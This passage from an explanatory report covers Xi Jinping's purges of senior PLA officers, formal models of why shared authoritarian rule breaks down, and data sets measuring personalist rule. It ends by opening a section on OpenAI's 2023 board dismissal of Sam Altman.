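Lin and colleagues counted 101 senior officers whom Xi had purged or might have purged since 2022. The party had officially expelled or dismissed 36. The other 65 had gone missing, which usually meant they had failed to appear at meetings where they were expected.

An officer's disappearance from public view is imperfect evidence that he has been removed. General Wang Qiang, commander of the central theater, disappeared and was probably under investigation, but he reappeared, and Xi replaced him only later. The CSIS total also leaves out officers ranked below lieutenant general or its naval equivalent, and any removals or disappearances after February 20, 2026. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the removals and disappearances affected about 52 percent of the 176 most senior posts in the armed forces.

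The Asia Society used a narrower measure, counting 27 officers who lost their seats in the national legislature between March 2023 and February 2026, according to NTD's *China Removes 9 Senior Officers as Military Purges Escalate*. The military delegation lost more members this way than any other.

Xi has started to fill the posts below the commission. By August 2026, new full generals had taken over some key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

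The commission has shrunk before. John Culver of the Brookings Institution writes in the CSIS collection that two rival groups in the army fought for control after the Tiananmen crackdown. Between 1989 and 1992 the commission went from ten members to four, and six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts. Deng ended the contest by removing the leaders of one group, the half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, and the party later rebuilt the commission. A small commission can therefore be temporary, although Culver judges the present purge more severe.

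### Strength, insecurity or corruption

Some analysts see the purges as evidence of Xi's strength. He removed five of the six generals on the commission, including the most prestigious soldier in the country, and no sign of armed resistance became public. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) quotes James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, who expects Xi's control to continue because "whoever controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA) controls the party". It also quotes Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defense official, who denies that Xi has concentrated personal power and says that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective.

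Others think Xi feared, or at least distrusted, his generals. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University, another contributor to the CSIS collection, suggests that Xi saw Zhang Youxia either as a direct political threat or as disloyal because Zhang was making too little progress toward Xi's military goals. Culver thinks Xi wants an army that would obey in a crisis like that of 1989, when senior commanders at first resisted sending troops against the protesters.

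The fate of Xi's appointees supports this view. He promoted 35 officers to the top rank from 2020 onward. Investigators appear to have pursued 32 of them, and Lin and colleagues count 29 who were later purged or may have been. Either Xi chose badly or he could not tell which generals he could rely on.

There was also real corruption. The Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, had purchasing problems dating back to its creation in 2015, and the party has purged all four of its past commanders. But Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a "red herring", arguing that everybody who rose to the top of the army had paid, taken or ignored bribes. If he is right, corruption explains why Xi could bring a case against any general he liked, but not why he chose these generals or when he acted. Fravel thinks the large number of officers involved points to dissatisfaction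 with the army's performance.

These explanations are compatible. Xi may be strong enough to remove any general and still worry about what a popular one could do. Khrushchev seems to have had the same worry about Marshal Zhukov in 1957. Zhang's combat record and family connections gave him standing independent of Xi. The official charge that he had undermined the chairman's authority suggests that this standing mattered more than the money, though the party would have had reasons to emphasize loyalty in any case.

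Xi may also have made himself less well informed. Christensen warns that if generals lost their posts for admitting that the army would not be ready on time, their replacements will tell Xi only good news. The commission was supposed to let him hear from several commanders at once, but Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University writes that it no longer works as a decision-making body.

### What outsiders cannot see, and the congress of 2027

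The party does not publish votes or minutes from the Politburo or the military commission. Foreign researchers can count absences and read official statements, but they do not know whether anyone argued for keeping Zhang Youxia, whether he had disobeyed a particular order, or how Xi and Zhang Shengmin now divide the commission's work. Some of the circulating accusations may be false. Christensen, for example, doubts that Zhang Youxia spied for the CIA.

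Outsiders also cannot tell whether Xi's colleagues could remove him. No colleague is known to have blocked a major decision of his in recent years, which fits one-person rule, but outsiders could have said much the same of Khrushchev just before he fell in 1964. Anyone plotting against Xi would need to approach Central Committee members and security officials privately, and would risk being accused of forming a small group.

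The next party congress will take place in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Observers widely expect Xi, who will be 74, to receive a fourth five-year term as party leader. Char does not expect the military commission's empty seats to be filled before the congress. Xi will have few obvious candidates. Early in 2026, Czin and Matthias found only three officers in the theater commands who were untouched by the purges and senior enough to join the commission, and none of the three was a full or alternate member of the Central Committee.

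The appointment of a civilian vice chairman of the Central Military Commission would reveal more about the succession than any other appointment. Xi took that post in 2010, two years before he became party leader. Brian Hart of CSIS expects Xi to remain in charge until at least 2032, so he would be surprised if Xi gave the post to anyone soon.

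## Formal models of why shared rule breaks down, 2008–2026

Xi Jinping's colleagues may not know whether they could remove him, because it would be dangerous to ask one another. Since the late 2000s, political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of such problems. In some, a leader's allies must decide whether to risk a rebellion. In others, nobody leads at first, and group members decide whom to expel.

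### Small gains and risky rebellions

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik (2009) modeled a leader and a ruling coalition whose joint support keeps the leader in power and whose members could together remove the leader. No court can enforce their agreement to share power. The leader can use the office to gain more power than agreed, and the coalition can deter this only by threatening a coup.

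The model repeats the same steps:

1. The leader decides whether to take some extra power in secret.
2. The allies see an imperfect sign of what the leader did.
3. They rebel or do nothing.
4. If they rebel and win, they replace the leader. If they lose or do nothing, the leader keeps any gain and starts the next round stronger.

The second step makes it hard to punish only the leaders who cheat. Suppose the allies think there is a one-in-five chance that the leader has cheated. A leader who cheats produces a suspicious sign four times in five, and an honest leader produces one by accident one time in five. After seeing such a sign, the allies should put the chance of cheating at only one half. If they rebel at every sign, half of their rebellions will be against an honest leader, but if they never rebel, no leader has a reason to be honest.

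In the fourth step, each power grab that goes unpunished makes the next one safer for the leader. Suppose the allies would lose as much from a failed rebellion as they would gain from a successful one, so they should rebel only if their chance of success is above 50 percent. That chance starts at 70 percent and falls by 10 percentage points with each grab. The allies should still rebel after the first grab, when their chance is 60 percent, but not after the third, when it is 40 percent, even if they then have proof of all three.

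Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the leader's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, and established once he has become too strong for that. The distinction helps explain why some dictators last a few months and others for decades, since a leader who survives the contested period has much less to fear from colleagues. Stalin's rise is the main example in *And Then There Was One!*, a chapter of Svolik's later book (Svolik 2012). But coups would also become rarer over a leader's time in office if some leaders were simply stronger from the start, because the weak ones would fall early.

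Svolik also counted how dictators lost power after the Second World War. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of the field, repeats his finding that coups removed 205 of the 303 who lost power outside the normal rules, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed another 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died in office or retired on schedule. It is good evidence that dictators who are overthrown usually fall to insiders, but it doesn't measure how often insiders who want to stop a leader succeed.

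### What a council lets the allies see

Regular meetings might help if the problem is uncertainty about the leader's conduct. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, a 2009 working paper by Boix and Svolik, added a council to a similar model. In their model, the leader promises the allies a share of the benefits of ruling, such as money or jobs. There is plenty to share in good years and nothing in a crisis, but only the leader knows which kind of year it is.

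Without a council, allies who receive nothing can't tell whether there was a crisis or the leader stole their share. To keep the leader honest, they have to be willing to rebel whenever they go unpaid, so a real crisis can bring down a leader who has kept every promise. If a council reviews the accounts, the allies can threaten to rebel only when the leader cheats or refuses to show them the books. This makes shared rule worth more to the leader, who then has less reason to undermine it.

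Boix and Svolik calculated how much a leader must care about the future to keep the bargain. Let δ be the value the leader puts on a benefit next year relative to the same benefit this year. Let c be the share of benefits promised to the allies, π the chance of a good year, and φ the chance that a rebellion by allies denied their share would succeed. Without a council, the leader keeps the bargain if δ is at least c / (c + φ(π − c)). With a council, the threshold is c / (c + πφ(1 − c)), which is lower whenever bad years are possible and a rebellion could succeed.

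If the allies are due 40 percent of the benefits and half of all years are good, the formulas give these values:

| Chance that a rebellion would succeed | Lowest δ without a council | Lowest δ with a council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0% | No leader complies | No leader complies |

A council helps most when the allies could plausibly win a rebellion, little when their chance is small, and not at all when they have none.

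A challenger's chance of replacing the leader depends on how much power the leader already has. Suppose ruling the country takes 60 percent of all the power in it. A leader with 20 percent needs allies who hold another 40. Outsiders hold the remaining 40 percent, so a challenger who wins over all of them still needs 20 from the leader's allies, or half of their power. If the leader's own share grows to 35 percent, the allies need to hold only 25, and the challenger must win over four-fifths of that.

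Each ally also has to guess what the others will do. In the model, each ally privately hears a slightly different version of the challenger's offer. An ally who is exactly undecided thinks every proportion of the others joining, from none to all, is equally likely. To that ally, a rebellion that needs half of the allies therefore has a 50 percent chance of failing, and one that needs four-fifths has an 80 percent chance. If the leader's payment and the punishment for a failed rebellion are each worth 1, the challenger must offer more than 1 in the first case and more than 1.6 in the second.

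Boix and Svolik note in a footnote that a stronger leader needs fewer allies and gives them less, so he gains less by cheating them. The overall effect of starting with more power is therefore ambiguous, although they expect institutions to collapse once the balance of power has shifted far enough toward the leader. A leader with more than the 60 percent in the example needs no allies. They expect frequent changes of leader when someone is strong enough to break promises but too weak to rule alone.

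Boix and Svolik's main case is the Soviet Politburo. Its formal rules hardly changed after Stalin's purges of 1936–38, but he now made decisions with four to eight colleagues whom he picked himself, and he set the time, place and agenda. In his last years his health failed and he was often away from Moscow. The others then met formally without him, with committees and regular agendas, 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952. Boix and Svolik think these habits prepared the collective leadership that followed his death. The timing supports their view, because the meetings became regular when the balance of power changed, under the same written rules.

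Mexico had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. After its leaders founded a ruling party in 1929, the country eventually had a peaceful change of president every six years. This fits the argument that institutions help sustain shared rule. But the ban on re-election may have mattered more than any information the party gave its members, because rivals could wait for the president's term to end.

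Boix and Svolik also found that dictators with such institutions stayed in power longer and survived economic downturns better. It is hard to know whether the institutions caused this, since a leader who expected to last could more easily tolerate a legislature. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, so having either can't be enough to restrain a leader.

The model makes a strong assumption, that a council reveals everything. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues instead that a party makes a leader's promises believable if it actually controls access to political posts and its members expect it to last. An ally who is passed over this year can then hope for promotion later. Stalin's rise suggests a further condition, that the leader must not control appointments within the party. The Soviet party did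 control the posts, but Stalin controlled the office that filled them.

### Coalitions that can expel their members

Boix and Svolik start with a leader, but many of the bodies in this history started without one. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin gave every member a known strength, which could stand for soldiers, money or votes. A group with more than a fixed share of the current members' total strength, normally half, can expel everyone else. The expelled members lose their strength for good. The survivors can then start expelling one another, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop.

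Each member wants above all to survive, and after that to share power with as few strong colleagues as possible. A coalition is self-enforcing unless it contains a subgroup that is strong enough to replace it, would want to, and could then survive. One person ruling alone is therefore always self-enforcing.

In a ruling group whose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two can expel the third because together they hold more than half of the total of 12. But if the two stronger members expelled the weakest, the member with strength 5 would hold more than half of the remaining 9 and could then expel the other. The member with strength 3 would face the same risk after joining either colleague to expel the other. Because the weaker member of any pair would be voting for their own removal, nobody can find a partner, and all three stay.

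If a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and a winning group needs more than 11. The newcomer can't rule alone but could win with the help of any one of the others. None of them should agree to help, because even two of them together have at most 9, and the newcomer would expel them next. The original three have 12 between them and already know that they would be safe with one another afterward, so they expel the newcomer, even though the newcomer is the strongest member. With a strength of 13, the newcomer would have had more than half of the total and could have expelled all three.

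This is roughly what happened to Beria, who was strong enough to frighten all his colleagues but not to beat them if they acted together. Under the model, groups of three should also be more common than pairs, because a pair is safe only if its members are exactly equal.

The same reasoning has odd results for larger groups. If five members have nearly equal strength, any three can expel the other two and then hold together. If there are seven, a winning group needs at least four members, and groups of four, five and six all contain three members who could expel the rest. Nobody can safely start an expulsion, so the seven stay together. Three of the five French Directors expelled the other two in 1797, and Switzerland's seven councillors have never tried anything similar. These cases are weak evidence for the model, because the French councils refilled the empty seats, which the model doesn't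 allow, and Swiss councillors have no power to expel anyone.

Raising the threshold can also make an expulsion more likely. Here is what happens to the members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 under different rules:

| Strength needed to expel others | Pairs that can act | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | Any two | All three stay, because no pair would be safe |
| More than two-thirds | Only 4 and 5 | They expel 3 |
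| More than three-quarters | None | All three stay |

Under the two-thirds rule, 5 can't expel 4 once 3 has gone, because 5 is less than two-thirds of 9. The rule was meant to protect the weakest member, but it protects the other two from each other, so they can safely expel 3. People who design voting rules tend to focus on how many votes an expulsion needs, but in this model they also have to consider who could expel whom afterward.

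### When strength changes hands

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, an expelled member's strength disappears, but in Rome Octavian took over Lepidus's legions. Inheritance changes the result for three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. If the member with 4 can inherit the weakest member's soldiers by helping the strongest expel him, he will have 7 against 5, which gives him a strong reason to help. The balance among the three holds only if none of them expects to inherit much.

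Small errors in measuring strength can also change the model's prediction. The triumvirs of 43 BC agreed on 20 legions each for Antony and Octavian and 3 for Lepidus. With those numbers, the model predicts that Antony and Octavian will expel Lepidus, but if either of them had one more legion, it predicts that all three will stay together. No Roman could have judged the balance that precisely. The model is better at explaining why members hesitate than at predicting what a particular group will do.

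Other researchers have let the relative strength of leaders and rivals change over time. Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013) describes purging as risky at first, since the intended victims may launch a coup, but useful later because it leaves fewer people able to launch one. A leader therefore has a reason to wait until rivals are weak or absent. For example, Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov just after sending him abroad.

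Sharing power can endanger a ruler because allies who receive real power can use it against the ruler, which Paine calls the "threat-enhancing effect." His example is the early Capetian kings of France, who were weaker than the most powerful dukes nominally under them. *Frenemies* (Cuttner 2021) models multi-stage purges and finds that a coalition within the elite can invite an attempted purge instead of deterring it. This is a plausible reason why leaders from Lenin to Xi have treated a small group of colleagues meeting on their own as a threat.

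### Beliefs, grudges and outside bodies

Boix and Svolik considered what would happen if every ally knew exactly what a challenger was offering. Over a wide range of offers, the allies could either all rebel or all stay loyal, depending on what they expected one another to do. Small private differences in what allies hear leave only one possible outcome. Boix and Svolik conclude that the distribution of power and rewards matters more than allies' expectations of one another.

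That seems too strong, because a public event that everyone sees, and knows the others have seen, can bring those expectations back. In Chile in 1988, Matthei told reporters before the commanders met that Pinochet seemed to have lost. This didn't add to Matthei's military strength, but the other commanders now knew that the public had heard it from a member of the junta, and Pinochet would have found it harder to pretend that the result was open.

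Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a regime's members can lose their influence over a dictator if they lack cohesion, even where power-sharing is widespread. Stalin's future victims on the Politburo of early 1926 had enough votes to stop him, but they disagreed about the peasants and distrusted one another. In a large group, each member may also wait for somebody else to resist first, because going first is dangerous and everybody benefits if resistance succeeds.

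The models also give little weight to past events. Boix and Svolik's allies react only to what happens in the current round, so earlier grudges can't affect their choices. Torigian found that old grudges and knowledge of past crimes mattered a great deal in the Soviet and Chinese contests. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that models built this way can't capture such effects, and their survey also leaves aside emotion, religion, culture and psychology. In *Trends in Political Science Research*, a review of work from 2018 to 2025, Song notes that newer studies give more weight to chance, routine and decisions that aren't rational.

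The models take as given who belongs to the group and whose strength counts, so they can miss the influence of people outside it. In June 1957 Khrushchev was losing seven to four in the Presidium, but he won after the Central Committee took over the decision. A model that included only the eleven Presidium members would have predicted his defeat.

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) make enforcement part of the definition of power-sharing, so a ruler who hands out money or titles has not really shared power unless the deal is hard to go back on. A ruler can make it harder by giving an outside body the job of enforcing the deal or by letting others control the agenda on some questions. But Meng, Paine and Powell note that where institutions are weak, a promise to respect a new institution is no more believable than the promise it was meant to support. Shared rule can still survive there if the other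 side has its own armed force, as Chile's navy and air force did. Paine's warning also applies here, because those forces could have been used to overthrow Pinochet.

### A takeover as a series of moves

In Svolik's model, the leader can only make one kind of move, taking a little more power. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, objects that this puts too much weight on whether the allies rebel. It makes a successful takeover look like luck or the allies' carelessness, when a weak leader may have chosen each step to avoid provoking them.

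Cheung sorted the actions of 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004 into three broad strategies and estimated how often each one followed another. Leaders' next moves depended on their earlier ones to a degree that outside circumstances could not explain. The finding supports treating a takeover as a process, though it doesn't show that leaders planned the whole sequence in advance. Cheung's argument doesn't require such planning, since a leader can use a lucky break to make another move possible.

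One of Cheung's examples is Mahathir Mohamad, who became prime minister of Malaysia in 1981. His party had strong rules and a long history of keeping individual politicians from dominating it. Over more than a decade he appointed his own people, changed the rules and made policy through new channels, and by the late 1990s he was able to depose his deputy and main challenger. The party met Magaloni's conditions about as well as any, and its strength may have slowed him, but it did not stop him.

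Cheung also compares Anwar Sadat and Saddam Hussein, who began their presidencies in very different positions. Sadat was surrounded by powerful colleagues when he became president of Egypt in 1970, and he weakened the ruling party and built one of his own. Saddam had gathered much of his power in Iraq while he was still vice president, so he faced far fewer constraints when he became president in 1979.

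Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin found that personal power often jumps after a failed coup rather than growing gradually. The attempt reveals who is disloyal and gives the leader a motive and an excuse to act against them. After the failed attempt to remove Khrushchev in 1957, for example, his supporters held most of the seats in the Presidium. A failed rebellion also strengthens the leader in Svolik's model, but these jumps make failure worse for the leader's allies than a steady series of small gains would suggest. Allies who expect this will be even slower to move against a leader who is taking power a little at a time.

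## Measuring personal rule and whether it reverses, 1999–2026

To test claims like Svolik's or Cheung's across many countries, researchers need to know how much power each leader personally held in each year. The best-known early data set did not record this. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes classified dictatorships as personalist, military or single-party. Her data excluded monarchies and covered regimes that had lasted at least three years in countries with a million or more people. Each regime kept one label throughout, so China would have had the same label under Mao as under Hu Jintao.

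In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz replaced the label with a score for every leader in every year. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021) treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate scales, so a regime can score high on two at once.

### The eight indicators and the score

For each year, coders answer eight questions about the leader:

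| Party and government | Armed forces and police |
| --- | --- |
| Does high office depend on personal loyalty to the leader? | Does the leader personally control the security services? |
| Did the leader create a new party after taking power? | Does the leader promote loyal officers or force others to retire? |
| Does the leader control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Has the leader created a guard, militia or other force loyal to the leader? |
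| Is that committee missing, or does it simply approve the leader's decisions? | Does the leader imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? |

Seven of these are yes-or-no questions, and the one about promoting officers has more than two possible answers, according to the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*.

The researchers combine the answers with a latent-trait model rather than adding up the yeses, which would treat every question as equally informative. The model assumes that each leader has a level of personal power that nobody can observe directly, and that a higher level makes each yes more likely. If θ is that level, the chance of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the level at which yes and no are equally likely, and a is how sharply the chance of a yes rises around b. The researchers estimate a and b for every question and θ for every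 leader in each year together, choosing the values that best fit all the answers.

An answer to a sharp question moves the estimate much more than an answer to a blunt one. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and b is 0.5. If a is 2, a yes raises the chance that θ = 1 from 50 to 73 percent. If a is 0.5, a yes raises it only to 56 percent.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, with an average of about 0.37. Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for 25 years after independence, scored 0 throughout, according to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda. But they also recorded him promoting loyal officers, so a score of 0 doesn't mean a complete lack of personal power. Fidel Castro was one of 28 leaders who first filled civilian posts with loyalists and later created a party. Their average score was 0.61. The scale has no natural unit, so this doesn't mean they had twice as much personal power as a leader who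 scored 0.3.

### How common it is and how early it starts

Personalist regimes rose from 23 percent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010, according to *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), published by the American think tank CNAS. Some of this increase may have happened without any leader gaining power. For example, if 23 of 100 autocracies are personalist and 42 of the others become democracies, the personalist share rises to 40 percent. Many one-party and military regimes did end around 1990. But CNAS also says that most new dictatorships show signs of personalism.

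Of the 466 dictators in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, 353 made a recorded move to control the armed forces, and 235 made one to control the party and civilian government. They usually moved early. Of the 166 leaders whose first step toward civilian control was to give out posts for loyalty, 83 percent took it in their first year. Scores for personal rule rise quickly in a leader's first years and level off after about 20, though half of all leaders leave office within about five years.

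Some of these early moves may really be powers the leader inherited. Raúl Castro shows every sign of personal control over the Cuban military in these data, but he took over a system his brother had built.

Some starting conditions make it easier for a leader to concentrate power. In the research that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review, founding presidents and leaders who came to power in a coup are less likely to build institutions that restrain them. Founding presidents tend to be popular, and coup leaders already control soldiers. Divisions among supporters also help, because the leader can bargain with each faction separately, as Stalin did in the 1920s. Oil income lets a leader pay supporters without sharing power, and a foreign protector makes a coup less likely to succeed.

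Leaders who won power through rebellion seem less inclined to take it from their comrades, perhaps because they need to keep sharing it with them. This is only a tendency, since Mao and Castro both came to power through rebellion and still established personal rule.

### Coups, war and how these regimes end

A leader's colleagues seem to change how they resist as the leader gains personal power. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (2022), by John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright, compared autocracies from 1946 to 2010. According to PoliSciData's summary, insiders facing a leader with little personal power tend to attempt coups that replace the leader but keep the regime. At middling levels they tend to attempt coups that would also overthrow the regime, and at the highest levels they turn to assassination. This order makes sense because colleagues who can no longer outvote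 or arrest a leader have fewer ways to remove one.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite studies in which personalist dictatorships also have a greater risk of war and repress their people more violently. Democracy Paradox's *Personalist Strongmen* (2023) adds that they are the most likely dictatorships to invest in nuclear weapons and the least likely to cooperate internationally. A leader whom no colleague can block may start a war that a committee would have rejected, and may hear less about the risks.

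When personalist regimes fall, they are less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, where another dictatorship followed Mobutu, and Somalia, where the state collapsed after Siad Barre. A personalist leader has often removed anyone capable of taking over. But weak parties and armies could make a country more prone to both personal rule and collapse, so the leader may not be the whole cause.

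Evidence that personal rule slows growth depends heavily on how personal rule is measured. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found average growth of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. They used a measure by Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner, based on facts such as how many posts the ruler holds. With the same measure, after allowing for earlier income and lasting differences between countries, a change from democracy to personalist autocracy was associated with a fall of about 1 percent in income per person in the first year. With the yearly index of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, the difference disappeared.

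Blattman and colleagues compared six measures and found correlations between them ranging from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Even the yearly index and an updated version of the older label, both created by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, had a correlation of only 0.43.

### Purges

The index counts a purge only when a leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial. Khrushchev's dismissal of Zhukov in 1957 would not count, nor would expelling a civilian rival from a committee.

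Leaders who purged late had already survived for years before they did so. To allow for this, the last column here takes Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's average time in office and removes the average time before the purge, so its figures are approximate:

| The leader's first steps | Leaders | Average years in office | Years in office after the purge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A purge alone | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
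| Loyal promotions and a purge together | 43 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Loyal promotions, then a purge | 20 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Loyal promotions and control of the security services, then a purge | 8 | 22.6 | 12.5 |

Leaders who promoted loyal officers first and purged others later stayed in power about as long after the purge as leaders who did both at once. Almost all of their apparent advantage came from the years before the purge. Purging without loyal officers in place still looks dangerous, and controlling the security services first still looks useful, but those two groups contain only 15 leaders in total.

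The timing of purges varied widely. In these data, Kim Il Sung purged about two years after he first appointed loyalists, while Deng waited until 1989, his eleventh year. Jun Koga Sudduth argues that leaders purge when a coup against them is temporarily unlikely to succeed, for example just after they have taken power in a coup themselves. About half of the 43 leaders who promoted and purged at the same time had come to power in a coup, which fits this argument.

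A failed coup creates another such opportunity. Laure Bokobza and colleagues found that dictators who survived one were especially likely to dismiss senior ministers and those in strategic posts, who are best placed to organize a second attempt whether or not they took part in the first.

It is harder to say how often a purge provokes the leader's removal, because the averages include tenures that ended in illness or retirement as well as in coups. Leaders also tend to purge when they expect to get away with it, so even a low rate of removal would be a poor guide to the risk to a weaker leader.

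### Whether personal power recedes

Researchers have studied how leaders gain personal power more closely than how they lose it. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda trace the order in which signs of personal control appear, and Cheung's strategies are all ways of gaining power. Neither gives a rate at which scores fall.

The average score rises during a leader's tenure and then levels off, which suggests that few leaders hand much power back to their colleagues. But the average for later years includes only leaders who stayed in power that long. The definitions also make a decline hard to detect. For example, the answer to whether a leader created the party can't change from yes to no while that leader stays. It should change to no as soon as a successor takes over, even if the successor controls the party just as tightly. The index could therefore understate reversals under one leader and overstate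 them when leadership changes.

Blattman and colleagues found that their six measures differ substantially in how often they record a country moving between democracy, institutionalized autocracy and personalist autocracy. To estimate reliably how often personal rule reverses, or by how much, researchers must first decide which measure to trust.

A leader who gives up offices may still hold power, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya. In 1969 he and other young officers overthrew the king, and he became chairman of a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council. He gave up the premiership in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974. His power seemed to be fading, but he kept command of the army. In 1975 some council members and several army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. The council shrank to five members and ceased to exist in 1977. Gaddafi also brought members of his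 own tribe into sensitive military and security posts, and he ruled until 2011.

Power has moved back to a group more clearly after a leader died or lost office, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and again after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. The first reversal was short, since by 1958 Khrushchev was both party leader and premier. According to PRI (2022), power-sharing after Mao's death lasted more than three decades, until the older leaders who had restrained Hu Jintao were too old or had retired and Xi could consolidate power.

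*In the Shadows of Great Men* tests whether retired leaders restrain their successors. It measures power from how often books and other publications in Google's digital library mention a politician's name, compared with other politicians active in the same country. It then follows the same leader as the influence of former leaders changes, which avoids comparing, for example, a Chinese leader with a Cuban one. Incumbents gained less power when influential former leaders were around. The clearest effect was on their freedom to appoint and dismiss senior officials and officers without anyone else's agreement.

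This protection is temporary because the former leaders eventually die. It is also uncommon. The *Online Appendix (Not for Publication) for In the Shadows of Great Men* records a living predecessor in only 29 percent of its 2,096 yearly observations. Counting names can mislead, since writers may mention a retired leader often because he was notorious. But the finding about appointments fits China in the 1980s, when Deng and other elders could remove a general secretary. The finding fits collective leadership less well, because the elder who restrained the new leader was also the most powerful person in the country.

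### Personalization in democracies

Leaders can also gain personal power without ending elections. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, built a yearly index of personalism in the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. It mainly measures whether leaders dominate the parties that back them, and it treats a leader who created their own party as a warning sign. The researchers' article *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* reports that personalism has risen in recent years.

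A party that owes its existence to its leader has little reason to restrain them. In ECPS's *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Frantz says that democracy is more likely to erode when such a party also has a legislative majority. The legislature can still formally stop the leader, but most of its members depend on the leader for their careers. Stalin's Central Committee had the same weakness, although voters in a democracy can still replace their legislators.

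Recent work studies dictatorships and democracies together. In *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion*, Richter, Llanos and colleagues (2025) look for observable steps by a chief executive and distinguish making a policy from carrying it out. A president who cannot get a law through the legislature might still gain power by choosing who enforces existing laws. Kuehn and colleagues argue that fixed labels hide such changes, because a country can remain a democracy while one person takes over more and more of its decisions.

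### Who counts as the leader

All these data sets score one leader at a time, which is a basic problem when leadership is collective. In the Soviet Union in 1954, a coder would have to choose between Malenkov and Khrushchev. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda start Deng's tenure in 1978, when Hua Guofeng still held all the top posts. That choice is reasonable, but coders could make it only because they knew who eventually won.

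True collective executives are also rare in the data, and Geddes's original rule left out any regime that lasted less than three years, so a junta that fell apart within months of taking power would not have appeared. The averages therefore mostly describe what happens after one person has become chief executive, and they are much weaker evidence about how a group of equals becomes unequal.

The eight indicators miss several ways a leader can take over a ruling group. None measures whether the leader controls the agenda, leaves seats empty or abolishes a term limit. Even if the data ran past 2010, Xi's removal of the presidential term limit in 2018 would not directly raise his score.

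Some indicators also overlap with the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A coder may conclude that a leader controls the security services partly because no coup has succeeded. A finding that such leaders survive longer would then partly reflect how they were coded. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing each indicator separately. *The Rush to Personalize* does this to make sure that purges alone do not explain its results on failed coups.

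Secrecy makes the scores less reliable for regimes whose leaders argue in private. Blattman and colleagues found broad agreement among their six measures that Chile under Pinochet was a personalist dictatorship. But Barros concluded from the junta's minutes that the other commanders had kept a real veto. Blattman and colleagues also define personalist rule as power in the hands of one person or a small elite. That definition may work well for studying economic growth, but it groups a junta whose members can still stop one another with a dictator whom nobody can stop.

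## Shared control at AI companies, 2023–2026

The data sets on personal rule cover governments, but some AI companies have also divided authority so that no one person would control their technology. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had such an arrangement, and in November 2023 four directors used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four left the board.

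### Four votes out of six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power without getting a seat on the board. Staff and investors had no vote. The directors chose new directors themselves, and a majority could remove another director or the chief executive.

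OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the others did not replace them. That left chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The empty seats helped Altman's opponents, although vacancies usually help a leader. Their four votes were a majority of the six remaining directors, but would have been one short on a full board of nine.

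Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic.

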